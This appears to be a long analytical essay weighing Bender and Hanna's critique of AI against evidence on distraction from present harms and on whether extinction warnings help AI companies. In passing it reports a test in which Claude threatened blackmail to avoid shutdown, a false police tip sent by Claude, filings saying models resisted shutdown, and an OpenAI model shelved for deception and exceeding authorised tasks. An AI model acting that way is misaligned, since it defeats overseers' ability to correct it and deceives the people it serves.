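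Their first reason is that "AI" is a marketing term. Companies use it for at least five kinds of automation: making decisions, classifying, recommending, transcribing or translating, and generating text and images. Putting them under one name makes each seem smarter than it is. A welfare office that would hesitate to use a spreadsheet to decide who gets benefits may trust "AI", because the same word covers a chatbot that talks like a person. Bender and Hanna advise readers to say "automation" and ask what the software automates. This is excellent advice for a welfare office, but like Broussard's remark that AI is just math, it doesn't address what the software might become able to do.

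The second reason comes from Bender's work as a linguist. A word has a form, which is its spelling or sound, and a meaning, which is what someone uses it to talk about. Fluent speakers take in both at once and rarely notice the difference. Bender explained to KQED that a language model is built from forms alone, since it learns only which pieces of words tend to go together. People who read its output imagine a mind that meant something by it, as they do with any language. In the 1960s people did this with ELIZA, a simple program that mostly turned its users' statements into questions. In Scientific American, Hanna and Bender compare today's models to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that displays a random stock phrase, which seems like an answer only because someone has asked a question.

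This is a good explanation of why people confide in chatbots and trust them too much. But it also predicts that the apparent intelligence should vanish when no human reader supplies it, and in mathematics it has not. In six papers dated 4 December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that certain four-dimensional shapes must all be ordinary spheres. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that the main result is proved in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean rejects a proof if any line fails to follow from the others, so passing the check does not depend on a reader imagining a mind behind the text.

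The result was not a fluke either. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months during a wave of AI results, more than in the 33 years before 2026 combined.

Bender and Hanna usually respond to impressive results by saying that the tests are bad. In May 2026 they discussed SWE-bench, a set of programming problems on which the best score had risen from 2 percent to 93.9 percent in under three years. Hanna said that it did not measure real work, and Bender said that the answers might have been in the training data. They had a point, since OpenAI had said in February that a widely used version of the test had lost its value, in part because models had seen some of the problems, as Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) records. But memorization could not explain how a model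 solved a problem that nobody had solved before.

Bender could still say that a machine which proves theorems does not understand them. Philosophers will probably argue about that for a long time, and skill at topology doesn't show that AI could run a factory or seize power. But the dispute about understanding has less to do with danger than Bender and Hanna suppose. Bender wrote in her 2024 newsletter that the fear of losing control rests on a belief that models will "combust into consciousness". Bentham's Bulldog replies that doomers have denied this many times. Nielsen goes further and thinks the greatest danger is the power AI will give to whoever uses it, so people who dismiss the risk because they find a rogue machine implausible do so too soon. Bender herself remarked on the podcast that plenty of viruses and bacteria can kill people. She meant that domination doesn't depend on intelligence,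 but her example also shows that something can be dangerous without understanding anything.

The two hosts also dealt quickly with a well-known experiment in which Claude, facing shutdown, threatened to reveal an executive's affair. Bender called it interactive fiction, which is fair, since the company, the executive and the affair were all invented. The experiment was a warning about what a model might do, and people can reasonably disagree about how much it proves. The false tip that Claude sent two months later, however, went to a real police site.

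Bender (2025) applies the same literary comparison to forecasts in *AI Doomerist Fandoms and Why We Call it Fan Fiction*. She complains that *AI 2027* and a Google DeepMind paper on dangerous capabilities borrow an imagined world from Bostrom and others and present it to policymakers as serious research. This is partly true of *AI 2027*, which is a story and makes sense mainly to readers who accept its assumptions. One assumption was that AI would soon do a large share of AI research, and laboratories now report that it does. When Krueger said something similar in May 2026, Hanna called it "bullshit" and asked for evidence.

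Neither Bender nor Hanna has softened her position. In January 2026 Bender published a reply to critics titled "Resistance Isn't Denialism". According to the archive of *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, her podcast with Hanna, the reply accuses boosters of trying to erase the work of people who resist AI. In November the description of a new episode on the podcast's page still referred to "AI safety" grifters.

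Reviewers have mostly liked the book for its account of present harms. Even LLRX's *Book Review: The AI Con* (2025), which finds the book not objective enough, agrees that data centers use dangerous amounts of energy. Bender and Hanna call AI useless and also say that it replaces writers. Both can be true, because a manager can fire a good writer and publish something worse, and they say that this is what happens. Bentham's Bulldog is therefore wrong to think they contradict themselves. In an extract on The AI Con's website, New Scientist says many of Bender and Hanna's arguments about harm are correct "regardless of whether you think these systems might be more powerful than they suggest". The police who arrested Porcha Woodruff relied on software that nobody would call superintelligent, and the case against what they did would be the same if a superintelligence were possible.

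## Does worry about extinction crowd out worry about present harms?

Crawford, Bender and Hanna have all claimed that worry about extinction draws attention away from present harms, and Narayanan and Kapoor did too for a time. None of them measured the effect.

Suppose someone counts newspaper articles to test whether worry about extinction crowds out worry about present harms. Before anyone warns about extinction, present harms get 100 articles a month and extinction gets none. A year later, present harms get 150 and extinction gets 100. Present harms have gained 50 articles a month, but their share of the total has fallen from 100 percent to 60 percent. Neither change shows whether worry about extinction crowded out worry about present harms. The share was bound to fall once extinction got any coverage, and the number of articles may have risen for an unrelated reason, such as the release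 of ChatGPT.

The figure that matters is the difference between the attention present harms would have had without extinction talk, A₀, and the attention they actually got, A₁:

displacement = A₀ − A₁

If newspapers publish 150 articles on present harms while extinction risk is also being discussed, that count can't show whether the extinction talk reduced or increased coverage of present harms. Without it, they might have published 180 articles, which would mean it reduced coverage by 30, or only 120, which would mean it increased coverage by 30. Nobody can observe how many they would have published.

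Worry about extinction is most likely to crowd out worry about present harms where something is scarce, such as front-page space, legislative time or foundation money. But an alarm can also attract more of these resources. In the chemical plant example, it drew reporters who then wrote about the wells. The balance may also differ between readers, editors, legislators and donors, so a finding about one group is weak evidence about the others.

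### The Zurich experiments

The best evidence is about readers and comes from three online experiments with 10,800 people, which the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June, and nobody took part twice.

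Each experiment had four main groups. One read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a few lines of text. Another read five about present harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated several possible effects of AI in up to three ways: whether AI could cause them, how likely they were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened.

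The extinction headlines alarmed people, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. This check was necessary because the headlines could not have distracted people who didn't take them in.

The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of *present* harms, compared with the control group. The figures in brackets are P values, adjusted because Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses. A low value means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

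| Rating of present harms | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Only one of the six results points toward distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less, by under half a point out of ten. The result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment. The clearest result in the table points the other way. In the first experiment, reading about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing present harms too. That effect shrank when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test. The three experiments had 69 registered hypotheses,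 so a few would pass an unadjusted threshold by luck. The safest reading is therefore that the headlines had little or no effect on concern about present harms.

Participants in every group of the third experiment also considered present harms more likely than catastrophe. But they rated the impact of the two about equally, probably because many of them weren't picturing everyone's death when they answered.

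The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Hoes as saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems. That qualification is sensible because the study's design leaves out several ways distraction could happen.

Participants could give both extinction and job losses a ten, so the experiments didn't test what happens when someone has to choose between them, as a senator with time for only one hearing does. Everyone in the experiments, including the control group, had also lived through 2023, so the experiments measured the effect of five more headlines on people who had probably already seen many like them. And because participants rated the risks only once, the experiments can't show how years of extinction stories affect what editors count as AI news or what foundations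 think is worth funding.

A newspaper story about extinction can also take space that would otherwise have gone to a story about present harms, such as wrongful arrests. This can happen even if the extinction story doesn't change any reader's opinion of those harms.

Still, the experiments rule out the simplest version of the claim, in which people have a fixed amount of worry about AI and direct it at whatever they read about last. Narayanan wrote in response to the paper that he had been "wrong about the distraction argument". He said he had changed his mind more than a year earlier, and not because of this study. He distinguished the effect on individual opinions, which Hoes and Gilardi tested, from the effect on groups that lobby for laws, and thought the evidence was against both.

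### What people worried about in 2025 and 2026

Polls can show whether the same people hold both worries outside an experiment. In late September 2026, the AP-NORC Center asked 2,140 American adults what the government's priorities for AI should be. About eight in ten said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

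The overlap between these two groups must be large. If 20 percent of adults do not give priority to human control and 20 percent do not give priority to workers, at most 40 percent leave out one or the other, so at least 60 percent give priority to both. Because the figures are rounded, the true minimum could be a little lower, but the actual overlap is probably higher. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver the reporters interviewed, said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and then brought up *Terminator*.

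"Human control" is a broad phrase, and some people who want it may be thinking of a chatbot that gives children bad advice. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, included a direct question about human survival, and 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten it. When asked to choose, 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent about AI agents acting on their own. So even when people have extinction in mind, many of them blame other people for the danger, which should ease Crawford's concern a little.

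In the same September poll, 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. A wave of warnings about rogue AI agents had come shortly before the poll. If such warnings made people forget the damage AI does to them now, this figure should have dropped.

YouGov (2025) found the two worries rising together. Between March and June 2025, the share of Americans concerned that AI would end the human race rose from 37 to 43 percent, and the share very concerned about deepfakes (fake video and audio) rose from 58 to 63 percent. The June poll had a margin of error of about 4 points, so neither rise is certain. But only 31 percent of workers thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in their industry, down from 48 percent in August 2024. The attention claim would predict that drop, but Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly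 wary of AI* (2026) found worry about job losses in general rising again in June 2026.

The political pattern is more informative. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern has risen since 2023 from 42 to 61 percent among liberals but has barely moved among conservatives, from 45 to 44 percent. Yet in the AP-NORC poll, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say that the government should minimize AI's environmental harm, which is the opposite of what we would expect if fear of extinction displaced other concerns about AI. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, lists this among the sharpest partisan differences in the survey.

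None of this measures A₀. Liberals might care even more about data centers if nobody had frightened them about superintelligence. But few voters seem to treat extinction as a political priority. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 percent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct and only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues.

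Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* describes a test of messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about risks to jobs and to children did most to make people want to act, and messages about extinction did least in every demographic group. The paper advises people who want tighter control of AI to campaign on everyday harms, because this would also create demand for rules against larger risks. If campaigners who worry about extinction take this advice, they will spend their money publicizing present harms.

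### Policies, searches and grants in 2023

Opinion polls leave out editors, funders and legislators. Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance, was one of the first to look for evidence about them. Prominent people had spent months asserting or denying that worry about extinction draws attention away from present harms, and in late 2023 he complained that nobody on either side had checked. Grunewald said he was closer to the side that worries about extinction. He examined five kinds of evidence and considered each weak.

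The most important area was policy. President Biden issued his executive order on AI in October 2023, five months after the extinction statement. It covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous models. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League and had warned that extinction talk diverts resources, called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference.

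Grunewald also reported a case against his view. Britain held an international AI Safety Summit that November. Three of its four roundtables on risks were about subjects related to extinction, and the other covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organizers explained that other bodies were already dealing with present harms. Grunewald thought this was partly reasonable, because extinction is necessarily an international problem, but he still counted the summit as some evidence of crowding out.

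His second source was Google search data. Searches for leading critics of present harms were at least as common after the burst of extinction coverage in spring 2023 as before it. He built a simple statistical model, in which interest in AI drives both kinds of search, to separate the effect of extinction talk from general excitement about AI. A one-standard-deviation increase in searches about extinction went with an increase of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and a decrease of 0.3 in searches for "copyright". Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

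The model works only if nothing else affects both kinds of search, and something surely does. For example, a newspaper article that quoted both Bostrom and Buolamwini would lead readers to look up both, which would appear in the model as extinction talk helping the League. The copyright result is no more reliable, because people search for that word for many reasons unrelated to AI.

Bender, Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker, three of the best-known people to call extinction talk a distraction, all abruptly gained Twitter followers around the time such talk took off. Journalists who covered the extinction statement needed someone to disagree with it, and readers who liked what the critics said could then follow them and hear about data workers and facial recognition.

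Grunewald found that organizations concerned with present harms were still getting large grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations in 2023. One was DAIR, the institute that published the reply to the pause letter. On 1 November that year, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

Grunewald finally considered the comparison with climate change that people worried about extinction often make. He found it unsatisfying because air pollution is involved in about a tenth of all deaths, so perhaps people should complain that climate change distracts from it. But rich countries began to take climate change seriously after they had reduced their air pollution, and poor countries never forgot about theirs. The example shows that concern about one environmental problem need not displace concern about another, but it can't show whether the same is true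 of AI.

### News, research and money since then

Later studies have counted what journalists write about. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles from six countries between January 2022 and October 2024 and used GPT-4o to find and classify the harms in them. They found 12,385 articles that described at least one harm. These are the shares for four of their seven categories in American outlets, and an article can belong to more than one category.

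| Kind of harm | Share of American articles |
|---|---|
| Social, economic and environmental damage | 37.3% |
| Malicious use, such as disinformation and cyberattacks | 31.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2% |
| Failures and limits of AI systems, including loss of control | 20.0% |

The last category covers extinction but also chatbots that break down or ignore their own rules, so extinction took up only part of that fifth. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) gave existential threats their own category, which had its highest share in Europe and the Middle East, at 9 percent of articles. In Europe, 52.2 percent of articles dealt with risks to society and 34.3 percent with legal problems and people's rights. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) likewise found that three leading American newspapers prioritized current effects over speculation about the future.

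These counts may surprise readers who remember 2023 for its warnings about extinction. Stories about extinction are memorable, and the critics who object to them are more likely than most people to read them. But the counts have weaknesses. Allaham and his colleagues could retrieve fewer than a fifth of the articles they identified, partly because of paywalls. They also pooled nearly three years of news, so the figures don't show whether coverage of discrimination dipped after May 2023. And not all coverage of "discrimination" is the kind that Bender and Hanna want. Left-wing outlets wrote about Porcha Woodruff's arrest, while right-wing outlets, which gave the category even more space, complained that Google's Gemini had drawn the Founding Fathers as people of color.

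If present harms get too little coverage, news about AI companies' products may be an older cause than worry about extinction. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes a British study from 2018 in which nearly 60 percent of articles about AI were about companies' products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the people and organizations that reporters cited came from the industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Five years before the extinction statement, product launches were already taking up space that could have gone to present harms, such as a teacher's wrongful dismissal. They probably still take up more space than extinction does.

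Research on present harms has also continued. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025), a review of 189 papers, describes a "massive surge" of work on fairness in AI over the previous five years, a period that includes the whole public argument about extinction. The review criticizes the quality of this work, because 82 percent of the papers never define bias and about 80 percent focus on gender.

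*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds a different pattern inside companies, where work on ethics and bias is far less prominent than in academic research, measured by citations. Safety and reliability make up 16 percent of corporate papers and 12 percent of academic ones. This is roughly what we would expect if the attention claim were true, since the laboratories whose leaders signed the extinction statement do less of the research that critics want. But "safety and reliability" includes much work unrelated to extinction, such as getting a model to give correct answers. Companies also have a commercial reason to study reliability, which customers pay for, and to avoid studying discrimination, which customers might sue over.

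Displacement should be easiest to see in funding, because a dollar can be spent only once, but the two causes mostly have different donors. Much of the money for research on extinction comes from effective altruists, who choose between AI, pandemics, farm animals and malaria. If they lost interest in extinction, they would be more likely to buy mosquito nets than to fund DAIR, a research institute that studies AI's present harms. On this view, global health loses most from extinction research. Donors who favor work on present harms have meanwhile increased their commitments. In October 2025, ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla, announced a five-year, $500 million program called Humanity AI.

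Bender and Hanna could reply that what matters is whom governments invite when they decide what the problem is, which counts of articles and grants don't measure. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the Zurich experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but says they leave open what happens to institutions. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential agendas for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented. Legislators won't pass laws about harms they can't see, so the laws they do pass offer a way to check for this gap.

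### Deepfakes, hiring and discrimination

Legislators have done a lot about deepfakes. Apps that fake nude pictures of classmates, one of Bender and Hanna's examples, led most American states to pass laws. In May 2025 Congress followed with the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2. A bill like this should have struggled if talk of extinction had used up Congress's interest in AI.

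In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed 17 bills on generative AI, several of them about deepfakes, and vetoed the bill meant to prevent catastrophes.

Rules on hiring and discrimination have had more trouble, though they started well. In July 2023, New York City began enforcing a law that requires employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias. An Illinois law against discriminatory use of AI by employers took effect in January 2026. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned several practices that critics had complained about for years, such as indiscriminately collecting people's photographs from the internet to build facial recognition databases. The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021. When the most powerful models later became a public worry, legislators added rules for them and kept the rules on hiring and credit.

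Then came the setbacks. They have fairly clear causes:

- **Biden's executive order.** President Trump rescinded it on his first day in office in January 2025. Its sections on discrimination and on dangerous models disappeared together.
- **Disparate impact.** In April 2025 Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases about practices that disadvantage a group without any proof of intent. Most discrimination by software is of this kind, because a formula has no intentions.
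- **Colorado.** The state passed a broad law against discrimination by AI in May 2024. Governor Jared Polis signed it but worried about its effect on the industry, and in August 2025 the legislature postponed it from the following February to June.
- **The European Union.** In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, including hiring and credit, by up to 16 months. Companies had complained about the burden, and the technical standards they needed were not ready.

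The people who weakened these rules said that the rules cost too much, that they would slow down American companies, or that anti-discrimination law had gone too far. Nobody involved argued that discrimination should wait because extinction was more urgent. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws singled out Colorado's, on the grounds that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce false results. Ortutay and Sanders report that he has also resisted slowing down AI because he fears that China would gain an advantage.

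Opponents of AI regulation have usually opposed both rules on present harms and rules on catastrophic risk. In the summer of 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, which would have blocked rules on hiring as well as rules on catastrophic risk. Child safety campaigners, state attorneys general and groups worried about extinction all fought the proposal, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Narayanan seems to have had cases like this in mind when he wrote that people worried about present harms and people worried about extinction had often benefited from each other despite their reluctance to work together.

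Some people who fear extinction make the distraction argument in reverse. They say campaigns against bias gave the word "safety" a bad name among Republicans, who now suspect that anyone who uses it wants to censor chatbots. They have about as much evidence for this as their critics had for the original argument in 2023, though Trump's objection to Colorado's law is consistent with it.

### After the Paris summit

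Governments ran something like an experiment when they stopped talking about extinction. The 2023 British summit was about safety. Its successor, held in Paris in February 2025, was called the AI Action Summit. The American vice president, JD Vance, said there that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. Much of the program covered work, culture and AI in the public interest, and about 60 countries signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI.

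This gives some support to the attention claim. A summit has only so many sessions, and when extinction became less prominent on the agenda, subjects that Crawford has written about for years became more prominent. But the declaration was not binding, and the United States and Britain still refused to sign it.

Britain is the most awkward case for people who deny that worry about extinction displaces any work on present harms. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, disinformation and images of child abuse. By then the government had set up an AI Safety Institute, whose scarce technical staff spent much of their time on severe risks. Three days after the Paris summit, ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute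 and announced that it would not focus on bias. The two kinds of work do compete at this institute, because an expert testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon cannot at the same time test whether another model discriminates against job applicants.

But the new name was not a victory for people who worry about superintelligence either. The ministers presented the change as part of a plan for economic growth, and they gave the institute a new team to study present harms from crime, including fraud and child abuse images. Bias lost priority to other present harms as well as to catastrophic ones.

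The order of events also doesn't fit the claim that worry about extinction draws attention away from present harms. If talk of extinction had been holding back laws against discrimination, those laws should have done better once officials lost interest in it. Instead, Colorado postponed its law six months after the Paris summit, and the European Commission proposed its delay three months later.

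## Do extinction warnings help companies raise money and sell products?

The motive claim is partly about money. If Bender and Hanna are right that extinction talk works as advertising, three things happen in turn:

1. A company says that its product could kill everyone.
2. Investors and customers conclude that the product must be very powerful.
3. They invest or buy more than they would have without the warning.

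The idea owes a lot to Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech. In his 2021 essay "You're Doing It Wrong", Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that takes an industry's boasts at face value and repeats them as warnings. Horning describes one of Vinsel's examples in *The postman always rings twice*. Critics of social media said the platforms could manipulate people very effectively, and the platforms were telling advertisers the same thing, on doubtful evidence.

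Vinsel's complaint was about critics of technology, most of whom had nothing to sell, and it also applies to some talk about present harms. For example, someone who warns that hiring software can see into an applicant's character is repeating the vendor's sales pitch. According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel complained again in 2024 that critical researchers prefer to study hyped new technologies that few people use yet. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied his idea to fears about AI and to people with something to sell.

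O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, makes the fullest case that extinction warnings help companies raise money. He argues that talk of superintelligence justifies enormous valuations for companies without steady profits, because ordinary measures of a business seem irrelevant if it is building humanity's last invention. He thinks this explains why Microsoft would put $13 billion into OpenAI. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, add that the talk helps companies hire, since the work sounds important. They state these benefits as facts, and their source for the effect on investment is an editorial in Nature. Later in the paper they urge people to test disputed claims empirically, and the claim that these warnings benefit companies should be tested that way too.

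### Whether money follows the warnings

Heads of AI companies have warned of extinction. Sam Altman said in 2015, the year he helped found OpenAI, that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" and that there would be great companies in the meantime. This remark has done more than most to make it believable that such warnings help companies raise money and sell products.

Some evidence suggests that warnings make AI seem more powerful. In the Zurich experiments, headlines about extinction raised readers' ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe. But customers don't pay for that capability, and the readers were ordinary adults, not fund managers. A better test would give two groups of investors the same business plan, add an extinction warning to one group's copy, and compare how much each group offered to invest.

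Without such a test, people usually point out that investment and warnings have grown together. The Decoder's *Claude maker Anthropic files for IPO with the SEC* reports that by the time Anthropic confidentially filed a draft for its share sale in 2026, it had raised $65 billion in its latest funding round and investors valued it at just under $1 trillion. But ChatGPT's success could have produced both trends by showing investors that people would pay for AI and showing worried researchers that AI was improving faster than they had expected. In that case, investment and warnings would both have grown even if no investor had ever read a warning.

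Microsoft had agreed to most of its $13 billion investment in OpenAI by January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT and four months before the extinction statement. That suggests the product mattered more than the statement, but Altman had already been talking about the end of the world for years, which may also have helped.

Warnings probably mattered more in those early years, when a laboratory with no product had little to show investors except its founders' description of what they planned to build. Investors in 2026 can look at sales. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, about 45 percent more than in the previous quarter. That growth was slow by the company's standards, which he attributes mainly to a period when its models compared poorly with those of its rivals. Anthropic told investors that new models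 drive usage and therefore revenue.

There is a better argument for the commercial claim than the one its supporters usually give. An investor comparing one investment with another can mostly ignore extinction, because none of them would pay anything if everyone were dead. An invented example shows what follows from this. Suppose an investor thinks a company will be worth $3 trillion if AI transforms the economy and $0.5 trillion if it doesn't, and puts the chance of a transformation at one in three. In trillions of dollars, the company is worth

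(1/3 × 3) + (2/3 × 0.5) ≈ 1.33

Then a warning persuades the investor that AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, and that if it does not, the chance of a transformation is one in two. Leaving out the case in which everyone dies, the company is now worth

(1/2 × 3) + (1/2 × 0.5) = 1.75

The warning has added more than $400 billion to the price, even though the investor believes it. But a frightening warning may also lead a court or a government to stop the company. If that would leave the company worth only $100 billion, a chance of about one in four is enough to cancel the gain. Extinction talk therefore raises the share price only while investors think nobody will act on it.

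### What Anthropic tells investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the document an American company must file before it first sells shares to the public. The risk section takes up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's filing (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). It runs to 69,800 words, more than four times as many as Meta used (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

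Anthropic tells investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", especially if people misuse it or let it act with little supervision. It says that AI models, including its own, have tried to avoid shutdown and behaved in ways that resemble blackmail, and that its models' abilities may grow faster than its safety measures. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, highlights a warning that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the cost of a catastrophe.

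Anthropic had little choice about including these warnings, though they could pass for the kind of advertising Bender and Hanna describe. The law requires companies to disclose serious risks, and investors can sue if a company leaves one out. Most of the 93 pages are about more ordinary problems, such as losing key staff, running short of computing power, or local opposition to data centers. Anthropic presents even the worst dangers as threats to its business. For example, it says an accident with another company's AI could cause a public backlash and strict regulation that would hurt Anthropic too. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company says little about the risks to everyone else.

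If fear of extinction attracted investors, Anthropic should have emphasized the risk in its filing. Mowshowitz, a blogger who takes extinction very seriously, read the filing closely and was disappointed to find that it mentioned existential risk only briefly, tried to make the company sound as normal as possible, and played down the danger "quite a lot". By his account, Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Many people who fear extinction consider using AI to improve AI the most dangerous thing a laboratory could do. Investors hear about it as a business plan, so they can see how powerful the product might become without a warning about extinction.

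One passage, from the founders' letter to future shareholders, does fit the critics' account. The founders write that building AI means harnessing "cognition itself", and that anything so powerful can do harm as well as good. The danger helps to show how powerful the product is, but they could have said the same about electricity, and the sentence doesn't mention extinction.

### What the warnings have cost

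On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco to stop them from developing more advanced models. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the non-profits use executives' own words as evidence. They quote both halves of Altman's remark about the end of the world and great companies, and a 2025 statement by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that there was about a 25 percent chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) adds Musk's statement that AI could lead to "civilization destruction".

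The plaintiffs rely on California's law against unfair business practices. They also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to public health or to people's enjoyment of their surroundings. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) quotes their complaint that no other industry is allowed to treat developing products "that could kill us all" as inevitable. Executives who have said that AI might kill everyone will find it hard to argue in court that the idea is absurd.

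No court had ruled by mid-November, and the case may well fail. If it succeeds, it will cost the companies far more than any warning could have earned them. Meta's leaders never signed the extinction statement, but keeping quiet did not protect the company. Calling for restraint also carries legal risks. Some heads of AI companies have said they would support slowing down, and Bot Mutiny mentions another lawsuit, which accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow down.

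Other legal trouble is more about what AI has already done. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June, saying that ChatGPT had harmed children, and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. In October eight states sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. Besides compensation, they asked for an order against self-improving models unless the company can ensure that these share human values. Altman's warnings may have made such requests sound more reasonable, but the states' complaints are about what ChatGPT told people.

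OpenAI has also given up sales, at least for a while. In September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. The loss was probably modest, because OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

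A warning that a model lies and exceeds its instructions makes it look less useful, so customers who believe the warning have a reason to buy something else. A bank, for example, does not want such software in its accounts department. Withholding a dangerous model might still impress some investors, so a cynic could call it good advertising.

### Warnings from people with little to gain

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. He accused them of racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, backed Coxon and put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, though he considered the risk from current models low. Samuel Marks, another senior safety researcher at Anthropic, agreed that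 AI could cause extinction and said that commercial pressure was one reason companies kept building it. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* and Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* both treated the resignation and the warnings as a problem for Anthropic's share sale. The Semafor article included a mock risk factor about the collapse of civilization.

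Hubinger and Marks stayed at Anthropic and may gain from its success, but Coxon left about a month before the company published its filing. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October, calling its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

On 8 October, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading laboratories. He used the risk of extinction to draw staff away from these companies, whereas Bristow and colleagues believe that talk of extinction helps companies hire. Bengio has some interest in the matter because he founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI and probably finds it easier to raise money when donors are worried. But that gives him no reason to help OpenAI or Anthropic make money.

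Critics can accept that all these people are sincere and still say they help the companies. Bristow and colleagues argue that well-meaning academics and campaigners can promote corporate interests without intending to. Coxon's resignation shows how this might happen. An investor who doesn't care about the gamble may notice only that a former employee believes Anthropic is heading straight for superintelligence. The investor has more reason to believe this from Coxon than from the company, because Coxon isn't trying to sell anything.

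An extinction warning could be sincere and still help a company raise money or sell products. But hostile warnings may scare away as many investors as they attract, especially if they lead to lawsuits.

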